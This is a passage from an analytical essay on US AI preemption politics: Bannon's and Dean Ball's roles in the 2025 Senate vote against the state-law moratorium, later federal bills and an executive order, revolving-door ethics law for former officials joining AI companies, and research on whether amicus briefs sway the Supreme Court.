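The two men also worked privately. Bannon phoned Blackburn and told her that his audience would back her if she dropped the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had dropped it, two hours before she confirmed it. Davis asked Trump to stay neutral. By Davis's account, Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz were pressing Trump to endorse the moratorium. Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m., which would have given nervous Republicans an excuse to vote for the moratorium, but he never issued one.

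Blackburn, Cantwell and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, sponsored the amendment to remove the provision, and the Senate voted on it at around 4.30 am on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The amendment passed 99–1, according to the official record reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* says he opposed all amendments on principle.

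The contest was closer than the lopsided result suggests. Once the amendment had a majority, senators had nothing to gain by defending an unpopular provision that was about to be removed. Blackburn was decisive because, if Johnson still held his earlier position, her return alone supplied the 51st vote.

### Who changed Blackburn's mind

Bannon takes credit for Blackburn's reversal, and some of his allies of convenience agree. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nguyen that events had basically gone as Bannon and Davis described. Republican staff and conservative lobbyists tracking the votes said the same. But a spokesperson for Blackburn disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

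There is a good alternative explanation for why Blackburn abandoned the deal. Late on the Sunday, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the compromise might not protect the child-safety and likeness laws it was supposed to exempt. Transformer reports that various advocacy groups brought the analysis to Senate leaders' attention on the Monday. If Blackburn had accepted the deal for those exemptions, learning that they might fail was reason enough to back out.

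Her statement fits both accounts. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The compromise was meant to protect children and creators. It did not cover conservatives, but in his pitch to the White House, Davis accused AI companies of harming children, stealing copyrights and cancelling conservatives. She may have picked up the reference to conservatives from Davis and Bannon, though it was also a common Republican complaint.

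State officials had been working against the moratorium for much longer. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On 18 June Blackburn had appeared at an online discussion of its dangers with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, Blackburn's own state. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, led the governors' letter, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Like Bannon, Sanders had worked in the first Trump White House, where she was press secretary.

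Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 100 consumer and children's groups also lobbied Congress. They gave senators of both parties a reason to object that was unrelated to hostility to Trump or to technology. But their weeks of lobbying had not stopped Blackburn from making the deal. According to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, the head of one group, Common Sense Media, said that just hours before the vote, the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

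The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues instead that the moratorium failed because Cruz had to contort it to fit the budget rules and used language that was broader than he publicly claimed. The drafting did give LawAI and Cantwell their best arguments.

The governors, attorneys general and children's groups probably made the moratorium vulnerable, and the faulty exemptions gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal. Bannon and Davis made it easier for her to leave that same day, because they could promise that Trump's most loyal voters would thank her. Bannon and Davis may have influenced Trump's silence more than Blackburn's vote, since no governor or charity is reported to have texted the president that night. The evidence that they influenced Trump comes almost entirely from Davis himself.

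### Ball's bargain

Ball was still working in the White House when the Senate voted. On 2 October 2025, two months after leaving, he published his own bill in *Be It Enacted* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025). He shared the administration's aim of limiting state laws but differed from Cruz on what to ask of AI companies in return.

Ball's bill has four main parts:

- Courts would go on applying the common law, the body of judge-made rules under which people can sue over injuries, to AI companies. Social media companies have a federal shield against many such suits, and Ball would not give AI developers one.
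- Developers that spend above a set amount on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- Developers with many monthly users would have to publish a model specification, which sets out how they intend their models to behave and what limits or biases they have imposed. An annex would cover changes for children.
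- For three years, states could not enact laws aimed at AI developers on four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

The two disclosure duties have different thresholds because they are meant for different companies. Character.AI, which runs popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish a specification but not a safety plan, because it spends too little on research. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but has no product for the public, so it would have to publish a safety plan but not a specification.

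States would keep their general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. They could also regulate the people who use AI. A state could restrict how therapists use a chatbot, or keep a product out of its schools, but it could not make the developer change the chatbot for customers in that state. The pause on state laws would expire after three years but the federal duties would be permanent, which makes the bargain less generous to developers than it first looks.

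Ball openly acknowledges the main objection, crediting Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, with the point that preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules. He accepts that nobody agrees about AI, but argues that this is a reason to wait, because states may otherwise regulate too early or regulate the wrong things. But the disagreement is also a reason to let a few states experiment. Ball took his safety disclosure rule from a law that California had just passed and many large companies had supported. His bill would have stopped states from passing another law of that kind for three years.

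Ball's bill is also weak politically. It would stop states from imposing mental health laws on developers, and a law on what a chatbot must do when a teenager mentions suicide could well count as one. Ball would rely on published specifications and lawsuits instead, but disclosure lets parents see a bad policy without changing it, and a lawsuit normally follows an injury. Child safety had just helped to sink the moratorium, so he was asking state lawmakers for restraint on the subject where they were least likely to offer it.

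### The defence bill and the executive order

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the Senate vote a clear rejection of a decade-long moratorium but sees lasting pressure to centralise authority over AI. Within five months of the vote, in November 2025, Trump called for a single federal standard, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, suggested adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The text of the proposal was not public, but LawAI took the late attempt to add it to such a bill as a sign that it might resemble the old moratorium.

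Many of the same people objected. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the plan "an insult to voters" and Sanders asked Congress to drop it, according to Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025). Bannon attacked it on War Room, as NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reports. Congress passed the defence bill without the plan. Bannon's contribution is harder to isolate here than in July, because no single senator's change of mind decided the matter.

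Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from money left over in the broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The funding threat resembles Cruz's Senate text and a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, which Ball had drafted while in office, to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

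Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order binds federal agencies, not the states, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

Bannon's supporters could do little about any of this. They had threatened senators who wanted to keep their seats, but Trump could sign an order without winning a vote.

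### State laws and federal bills in 2026

Colorado was the administration's main target. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based mostly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado had been trying to revise the law since well before the order.

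The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's original AI law wherever they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

The most serious attempt at a statute came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, while placing new duties on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the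 draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and four other cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to publish how they manage risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from adding obligations on those three subjects, but they could still protect minors, regulate the users of AI and choose what their own agencies buy.

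| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None |
| Cruz's Senate text, June 2025 | States that regulate AI within ten years lose access to a $500 million fund | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | The same for five years, with exceptions for child safety and likenesses | None |
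| Ball's bill, October 2025 | No new laws aimed at developers on four subjects for three years | Publish safety plans and model specifications |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws specifically on the development of models for three years | Meet a federal safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on developers over transparency, audits or incident reports | Publish risk information, submit to audits, report incidents |

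None of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) write that the new Congress could pass a federal standard, but they expect the patchwork of state laws to continue. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised plan that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand.

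### What each method achieved

Bannon mobilised voters to frighten legislators, and the clearest sign of his influence is in an actual decision. His evidence on the citation test is mixed, because Blackburn evidently told him of her decision before she told the public, but her office denies that he caused it. On the match test, the timing fits very closely, but the content is weaker evidence because hundreds of organisations and officials had also asked the Senate to remove the provision. His case is weakest on the rival-cause test, because LawAI's analysis, pressure from the states and the Senate's small margin could also explain the outcome. He probably influenced when the moratorium failed, and perhaps whether Trump tried to save it.

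Senators listened to him because his audience votes in Republican primaries. His time in the White House contributed little directly, and he offered no inside knowledge of AI policy. A podcaster with the same audience and no government service might have had as much influence.

The method has been much less useful for getting new rules adopted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Bannon was one of more than 60 Trump allies who asked the president in May 2026 to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Later that week Trump refused to sign even a milder order, and the version he signed in June made early government access voluntary. Blocking the moratorium had taken only four Republican senators, but a compulsory licensing system would need the president's agreement or majorities large enough to override his veto.

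Ball's method, handing officials a finished text, has had less visible influence. The 2026 bills do resemble his draft. Both his draft and the Great American AI Act included a three-year pause on state laws, which he combined with disclosure duties for frontier developers and the Act combined with a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act also leaves states free to regulate users and government purchases, as he had suggested. But it requires audits, which his bill did not, and it has no counterpart to his model specification. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan appears to have credited him.

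Here too, there are strong explanations other than Ball's influence. Anyone who wanted a model for disclosure rules could use California's law, and Obernolte had wanted a federal framework for years. Bullock dates the White House's new interest in safety to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the Mythos model and its hacking abilities. Ball had proposed a similar bargain six months earlier without much visible effect. The measures that most clearly reflect his ideas, including the order's funding threat and a 2025 order on "woke AI" that he helped write, trace back to his months in government.

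Bannon may even have helped Ball. After 99 senators voted against preemption that offered nothing in return, its supporters had to offer something, and Ball had already proposed modest federal duties for developers. But his proposal depends on developers getting relief from state laws in exchange for those duties. Under the federal floor that Trahan now proposes, they would take on federal duties and still have to comply with any stricter state laws.

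## Former advisers who join AI companies

When Trahan published her plan for a federal minimum in November 2026, Ball had been working at OpenAI for four months. People in Washington call this movement between government posts and the companies those posts affect the revolving door. American law lets former officials take almost any such job and limits only some of what they may then say to the government. People therefore argue mostly about the motives for these moves, which are much harder to check than their legality.

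### Who went where

Ball announced his move to OpenAI on 18 June 2026 and started on 6 July. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he describes his team, Strategic Futures, as a small group that reports to the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. It covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the effect on jobs, and relations between frontier developers and governments. It also works on proposals for legislation and on how OpenAI governs itself.

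Earlier that year Ball had supported Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, in court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists him among the amici for both the emergency motion and the main case. He writes that when OpenAI approached him, he had been thinking about "going in" for a few months because he expected the developers to make some of the most important decisions about AI themselves.

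Under the terms he published, nobody at OpenAI approves his newsletter, X posts or forthcoming book, and he can publicly disagree with the company. He says he would not have taken the job otherwise. The exceptions to this freedom include confidential company plans and lawsuits involving OpenAI, so he might have to stay quiet about a case like the one he had just joined as an amicus.

Tarun Chhabra led the development of US export control policy at the National Security Council between 2021 and 2025, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. By December 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security policy and was asking senators for tighter export controls.

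Other former officials have joined AI companies' boards. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, to its board and the board's safety and security committee (OpenAI, 2024). He led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until earlier that year, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

Anthropic added Chris Liddell to its board on 13 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Liddell had been Microsoft's chief financial officer and then a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, when he helped oversee technology and regulatory policy (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*, 2026).

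Anthropic later hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had worked in Obama's White House, to run its global affairs. His duties include managing relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Anthropic says he has worked in the White House and federal agencies under three presidents.

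Anthropic also has an advisory council for its government work. In August 2025, it named eleven members, including Patrick Shanahan, an acting defense secretary under Trump, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA (Anthropic, 2025). Two others had run the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, one under Trump and one under Biden. The council is meant to find national security uses for Anthropic's models and deepen the company's partnerships with government.

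Two of the council's members, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, were also serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), a witness biography the commission published that February, gives his Hoover Institution fellowship in the heading and his job at Anthropic only in the text below. If Hodges and Kuiken still held both posts, two of the commissioners he was addressing also advised his employer. That isn't improper in itself, but someone who read only the heading would have missed the connection.

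Former government lawyers help Anthropic too. Its team in the Washington appeal includes Joshua Geltzer, Biden's former National Security Council lawyer, and Michael Mongan, a former solicitor general of California. Christopher Fonzone, who sits on Anthropic's advisory council, once led the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows.

These people did not protect Anthropic from the administration, if the company hoped they would. Trump and Hegseth acted against it two weeks after Liddell joined the board, and by then Shanahan had been on the council for six months.

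### What American law forbids

The main statute is 18 U.S.C. § 207, a criminal law. It limits the contact former executive branch officials can have with the government when they intend to influence it on someone else's behalf.

| Restriction | Whom it covers | What they may not do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bar | Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties | Contact an agency or a court about that matter | As long as the matter does |
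| Two-year bar | Anyone who had such a matter under their official responsibility in their last year | The same | Two years |
| Cooling-off for senior staff | Officials above a pay threshold, generals and admirals, and some White House aides | Contact their old agency to seek any official action | One year |
| Cooling-off for very senior staff | The vice president, cabinet members and the top White House aides | The same, and contact top officials in other agencies | Two years |

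Matters involving specific parties include contracts, licence applications, investigations and lawsuits. The two cooling-off periods are broader because they cover subjects the official never worked on, including general policy.

None of these restrictions stops anyone from taking a job. They also generally allow a former official to tell an employer whom to call and what to say, as long as someone else makes the call. A 2017 defence law is stricter for recently retired generals and admirals, because its ban on lobbying about Defense Department matters covers preparing for contacts as well as making them. The ban lasted two years for a four-star general such as Nakasone, but it did not stop him from joining a board within months of leaving.

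Section 207 also leaves former executive branch officials free to lobby Congress. Chhabra testified for Anthropic less than eleven months after Biden's term ended. He had probably ranked high enough to count as "senior", and if so, he could not yet have made the same requests to the staff of the National Security Council. Biden's appointees had also signed an ethics pledge with a longer cooling-off period, but Trump revoked the order that required it in January 2025.

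Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars officials who are still in government from working on a particular matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules extend this ban to officials who have taken some earlier steps, such as sending the company a CV. Neither the statute nor the rules apply to an official who only hopes to work for an AI company later.

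### Could Ball lobby on his own plan?

Section 207 restricts Ball very little, even though he drafted the AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI eleven months after leaving the White House.

The Action Plan sets goals for a whole industry, so it is not a matter involving specific parties. Regulations from the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the statute for the executive branch, expressly exclude from that category general legislation and rulemaking, as well as setting general policies, standards and objectives. Drafting the plan therefore triggers neither the permanent bar nor the two-year bar, so Ball could ask the Commerce Department to carry out one of his own recommendations in a way that suits OpenAI.

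The one-year cooling-off period would apply to Ball only if he had counted as senior staff, which for most civilian officials meant a basic salary of about $195,000 or more in 2025. If he did, he could not lobby anyone in the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP and the National Security Council, until August 2026. The restriction would have overlapped with his new job by less than two months, and he could have spoken to Congress and most departments throughout.

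The permanent bar covers courts, so it can apply to amicus briefs, but only when a former official acts for somebody else. Under the ethics regulations, former officials do not act for another person merely because they support that person or make an argument that would benefit that person. Ball could therefore sign, in his own name, a brief that helped Anthropic. The cooling-off period for senior staff does not cover courts.

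By contrast, someone who had negotiated Anthropic's July 2025 contract could never represent either Anthropic or OpenAI before an agency or a court in a dispute over it, because a contract names its parties. Ball wrote that he had not worked on the deal. Lawyers have to be especially careful, since representing clients is their job. If Geltzer had worked on Anthropic's original agreement under Biden, he would have needed to establish before taking the case that the 2026 designation was a different matter. Nothing suggests that he had worked on that agreement.

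### The British approach

In Britain, former ministers must seek advice on whether to take a new job if they left office less than two years earlier. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister until July 2024, therefore had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before becoming a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. He was still a member of Parliament when he took the job.

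Sunak's AI work in office had been on general policy, much like Ball's. He had hosted the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which Anthropic attended, and created the institute that tests frontier models for the British government. Most of this would have been irrelevant under Section 207, but the committee considered how the job would look and saw a reasonable concern that people might think he was offering Anthropic unfair access and influence within the government.

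Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, was allowed to take a job at Anthropic on certain conditions. He could not lobby the British government for the company until two years after he left office. He also could not advise it on bids for British government contracts or use privileged information from his time as prime minister. Sunak said his role would concern global strategy rather than British policy, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

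The British conditions are broader than § 207, and the committee published them with its reasons. But breaking them is not a crime, and the committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished the committee that same month and gave its work on ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. In the United States, the public knows the terms of Ball's job mostly because he chose to describe them.

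### The case against these moves

Critics make two main complaints. The first is that officials who hope for a job at an AI company may go easy on the industry while still in office, even if no one has offered them anything. The second is that once former officials join a company, their salary may affect which arguments they find convincing, while readers may still treat them as independent experts.

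The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, profiled Ball in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (August 2026). The profile describes him as the primary architect of two executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centres and one to promote exports of American AI. OpenAI needs data centres and foreign customers, so he helped his future employer while he was in government. The profile adds that he supports federal preemption, one of OpenAI's main lobbying aims, and that he and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for some harms.

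OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying related to AI and other technology in the first half of 2026, by the Revolving Door Project's count, and paid four outside firms another $660,000. The profile also describes Ball's connections through the Foundation for American Innovation, where he remains a fellow. Michael Kratsios, his former boss at OSTP, used to be on the foundation's board. The foundation's former AI policy director is now a senior adviser at the Commerce Department centre that evaluates frontier models, including OpenAI's.

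The profile does not accuse Ball of breaking any rule. It lists his connections but includes little about what he did with them. The orders helped the whole industry, including Anthropic, and Ball went to a think tank before joining OpenAI.

The profile lists Ball, in passing, as an adviser to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models from OpenAI and its competitors. An OpenAI executive who advises one of the company's outside evaluators has a more specific conflict of interest, whatever he believes about regulation. But Ball may have given up the METR role by the time he joined OpenAI. The profile's list closely matches the biography he used before then, and in his own announcement he said only that he would stay at the foundation.

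Nakasone's appointment drew a different complaint, about surveillance. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products, according to Roytburg (2024). He was concerned about what a former NSA director's role at the company might mean for people who type their private thoughts into ChatGPT. Post-employment rules don't protect against this, because they restrict what a former official says to the government, not what the company does with its data.

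### The reply

AI companies have work that only former officials can do well. Anthropic was building safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration to stop its models from revealing how to make nuclear weapons. Very few people outside government know which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and the two former heads of that agency are among them. The government also benefits if a company understands how to protect its models from foreign spies. OpenAI gave a similar reason for appointing Nakasone.

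Stricter rules could also discourage people from entering government. Ball's White House job lasted from April to August 2025. Someone facing a two-year ban on working in their field after four months of service might well stay at a think tank, and the government would have to rely more on people who already had industry money.

Kwon welcomed Ball in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), saying that they "won't always agree on everything" and that this was a good thing. Until a disagreement harms OpenAI's interests, the statement is weak evidence that the company welcomes criticism, because companies say similar things about most new hires with strong opinions.

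Ball's earlier record is better evidence. He filed a brief supporting Anthropic after the Pentagon turned to OpenAI for classified work, so a win for Anthropic might have taken business from OpenAI. This took less courage than it might seem, because OpenAI employees had filed their own brief supporting Anthropic and probably admired him for his. He had also warned readers about the motives of companies like OpenAI in a 2024 essay about open models.

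### Ball before and after

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and charge for access, which gives them a reason to want restrictions on open competitors.

In *On Civilizational Triumph* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Ball argued that America had won earlier contests in computing by giving software away, and would probably have to lead in open AI to win again. He wrote that closed developers might well profit from persuading the government to ban open frontier models, and that a ban would leave AI "controlled exclusively by the largest corporations on Earth". That November he also co-wrote an article urging the United States to win the open-source AI race (Just Security, *Dean W. Ball*).

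Within two weeks of starting at OpenAI, Ball sounded much more critical of open-weight models. After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, he wrote on X that such models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down, because they discourage investment in the frontier. He also argued that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes him calling this "a dystopian hellscape".

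Ball also predicted that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own benefit. Emil Michael called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot"; in the spring, Ball had attacked Michael's action against Anthropic. Ball replied that he had not meant to recommend discouraging Chinese AI through regulatory risk.

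Sacks's question was fair, but a motive doesn't determine whether an argument is right. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, agreed with Ball that cheap open models cut the profits frontier developers can reinvest and make those developers less attractive to investors. Lambert thought the resulting slowdown in frontier development was good for society. He also described Ball as personally supportive of open models.

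Stout (2026) also argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Ball is wrong about the economics, without appealing to who pays him. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows does, yet private companies built Android and much of cloud computing on top of it, and no state had to take over. Stout adds that customers who need frontier models will keep paying for them, and that if they don't, they have decided the extra capability isn't worth the price.

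Ball had certainly shifted his emphasis from the benefits of open models for America to their effect on investment. It is much less clear that his OpenAI salary caused the change. He did not call for a ban, and he had already written in 2024 that frontier models might one day become too dangerous to publish. The best open model in July 2026 was also Chinese and nearly level with the leading American models, a situation he had feared but not faced before.

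OpenAI then took a friendlier line on open models than Ball had. It signed a letter dated 24 July that defended open weights, though after most of the other companies had signed, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. This suggests that Ball had not been speaking for his employer.

The timing of Ball's hiring makes it hard to compare his views before and after he joined OpenAI. In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June, Ball complained that each week of delay in releasing frontier models shortens the brief period when developers can earn back their costs. That argument helps OpenAI, whose job offer he had accepted, though he had not yet started. He had been thinking about joining a developer for months, so even what he wrote in the spring may not count as "before". His opinions from 2024 are a safer baseline. He opposed SB 1047 then, so OpenAI's salary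 cannot explain that position.

In his announcement, Ball also warned readers that his tone would change. He said he has always tried to match his writing to his job and would have to find the right register at OpenAI. If he sounds more cautious in 2027, readers will not know whether his views have changed or only his tone.

Some of what he has said since joining could cost his employer money. In August 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of frontier developers asking governments to work out how they could slow AI down. In an interview, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026), he suggested holding back advances in intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers make models easier to monitor. He also said he had never liked the title of the plan he drafted, *Winning the Race*, and had written this after leaving the White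 House.

That October, Ball told an audience at Harvard to reject the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force in society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. Ball had written in an earlier post for the same blog, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy.

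These statements are evidence that he doesn't simply repeat what suits OpenAI, but they don't rule out a subtler influence. A general warning about concentrated power does a company little harm, and a slowdown that applied to everyone might even protect the leading companies. Support for a specific rule that OpenAI was lobbying against would be much stronger evidence of his independence.

### Chhabra before and after

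Chhabra's case looks simpler because he wanted tight export controls in both jobs, but his opinion of the controls he had helped to design changed. In testimony previewed by the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*, he said that Biden's "watershed efforts" with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had not gone far or fast enough to stop China from stockpiling chip-making equipment.

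He may have changed his mind to suit Anthropic's commercial interest in tight controls, or because he watched China build up its stocks. He may also have held his current view all along but kept it private, since a White House official cannot publicly call the president's policy too slow. His public statements are consistent with all three explanations.

His consistency does not prove that he is independent either. Companies tend to hire people who already agree with them, so Anthropic could have gained a useful advocate without changing his opinions. His salary would then affect how often the public hears his views and how well he can prepare them.

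The best evidence would be his recommendations inside the White House before he had any prospect of working for Anthropic. But Biden's presidential records do not open to public requests until January 2030, and national security papers can stay closed for much longer.

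## What research says about former officials' influence

Most advisers' records, like Chhabra's, will stay closed for years, so researchers have mostly compared large numbers of cases. Their results are a useful check on famous single cases, including the university admissions case that was former American officials' best-known success in court.

### The retired officers and the Michigan law school

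The University of Michigan's law school rejected Barbara Grutter, a white applicant, and she sued over its use of race in admissions. Her case, Grutter v. Bollinger, reached the Supreme Court in 2003. Twenty-nine former military leaders and officials filed an amicus brief supporting the university. *Consolidated Brief of Lt. Gen. Julius W. Becton, Jr* (Becton, Blair and colleagues) lists the former defense secretary William Cohen and the retired general Wesley Clark among them. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Military Men Back Admissions Policy* also named Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

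The retired officers argued in their brief that the armed forces needed a racially diverse officer corps, and could not get one unless the military academies and college officer-training programmes took race into account. George W. Bush's administration was arguing against the university, so the government's lawyer was not going to make this case. At the hearing, justices questioned him about the officers' brief.

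The university's law school won five to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted the officers in the majority opinion and agreed that only "a small step" separated the military's needs from those of other selective institutions. The National Association of Scholars, which opposes racial preferences, complained in *Retired Officers Join Obama Administration in Fisher Case* (2012) that O'Connor had relied partly on the brief.

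The case does very well on the citation and match tests. It does less well on the rival-cause test, because O'Connor also cited large companies that had told the Court they needed diverse graduates. She could also build on a 1978 opinion that had accepted diversity as a reason to consider race. The officers may have given her a better argument without changing her vote.

Retired officers made the same argument in later admissions cases, including the challenges to Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In 2022 they warned that overruling Grutter would damage the military's cohesion and effectiveness, according to The Hill's *Former military officers urge Supreme Court to uphold affirmative action in colleges*, and this time the sitting administration agreed with them.

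The Court ruled against both universities in 2023. In a footnote, which the National Association of Scholars quotes, the majority declined to decide whether the military academies could keep considering race, because they might have "potentially distinct interests". The footnote attributes the argument to the federal government and does not mention the retired officers. The argument had helped to justify race-conscious admissions nationwide in 2003, but now it supported, at most, an exception for a few academies.

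The exception did not last long. Supporters of rejected applicants sued West Point and the Naval Academy within months. In 2024, a federal judge in Maryland upheld the Naval Academy's policy after a trial, but the academies stopped considering race in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

Between 2003 and 2023, the Court's membership changed much more than the officers' argument. Clarence Thomas was the only justice who took part in both decisions, and he voted against the officers' side each time.

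### Whether briefs help a party win

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) uses all 6,141 cases the Court heard and decided between 1946 and 1995 to compare three theories of how judges decide. If judges mainly apply the law, a brief should help when it contains something useful that the parties left out. If judges vote according to their politics, briefs should make no difference. If judges want the approval of organised groups, the side with more briefs should win more often.

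In cases without amicus briefs, the petitioner, who asks the Court to overturn a ruling, won 60% of the time. The Court chooses which cases to hear and often picks those it thinks a lower court got wrong, so the respondent, who defends the ruling, starts at a disadvantage. The table compares the petitioner's success rate in cases with amicus briefs to this 60% benchmark, which Kearney and Merrill adjusted slightly for some comparisons.

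| Amicus briefs | Change in the petitioner's win rate |
|---|---|
| Average brief for the petitioner | Less than 1 point higher |
| Average brief for the respondent | About 7 points lower |
| One for the petitioner, none for the respondent | Nearly 7 points higher |
| Two for the petitioner, none for the respondent | More than 10 points higher |
| Three or more for the petitioner, none for the respondent | About 1 point lower |
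| Only one cited by the Court, for the petitioner | Less than 2 points higher |
| Only one cited by the Court, for the respondent | About 7 points lower |

Briefs supporting respondents seem to help more than briefs supporting petitioners. Kearney and Merrill suggest this is because petitioners usually need a very good lawyer to get the Court to take their case, while respondents are more likely to have a lawyer who misses something. If so, former officials can help most when a party's lawyers are weak. Anthropic's lawyers were experienced and had already made most of the former officials' legal arguments.

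Large numbers of briefs did not seem to help. Justice Antonin Scalia had suspected that they helped in a 1996 case about the confidentiality of psychotherapy, in which fourteen briefs supported the winning side and none supported the other. Kearney and Merrill found no other case in fifty years as lopsided, so they had to group together all cases with three or more briefs on one side. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a case with fifteen, but it makes Anthropic's loss in Washington, with fifteen briefs to the government's one, less surprising.

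A citation to an amicus brief does not prove that the brief influenced the decision. Kearney and Merrill found 427 cases in which the Court cited just one amicus brief and clearly ruled for or against the side it supported. Those briefs were on the winning side about as often as the average brief. A judge may cite a brief in order to reject it. Feldman (2026), in *The Rise of Scholars' Amicus Briefs*, also questions what more recent citations to academics' briefs show, since the briefs may have persuaded the justices or only helped them justify a decision.

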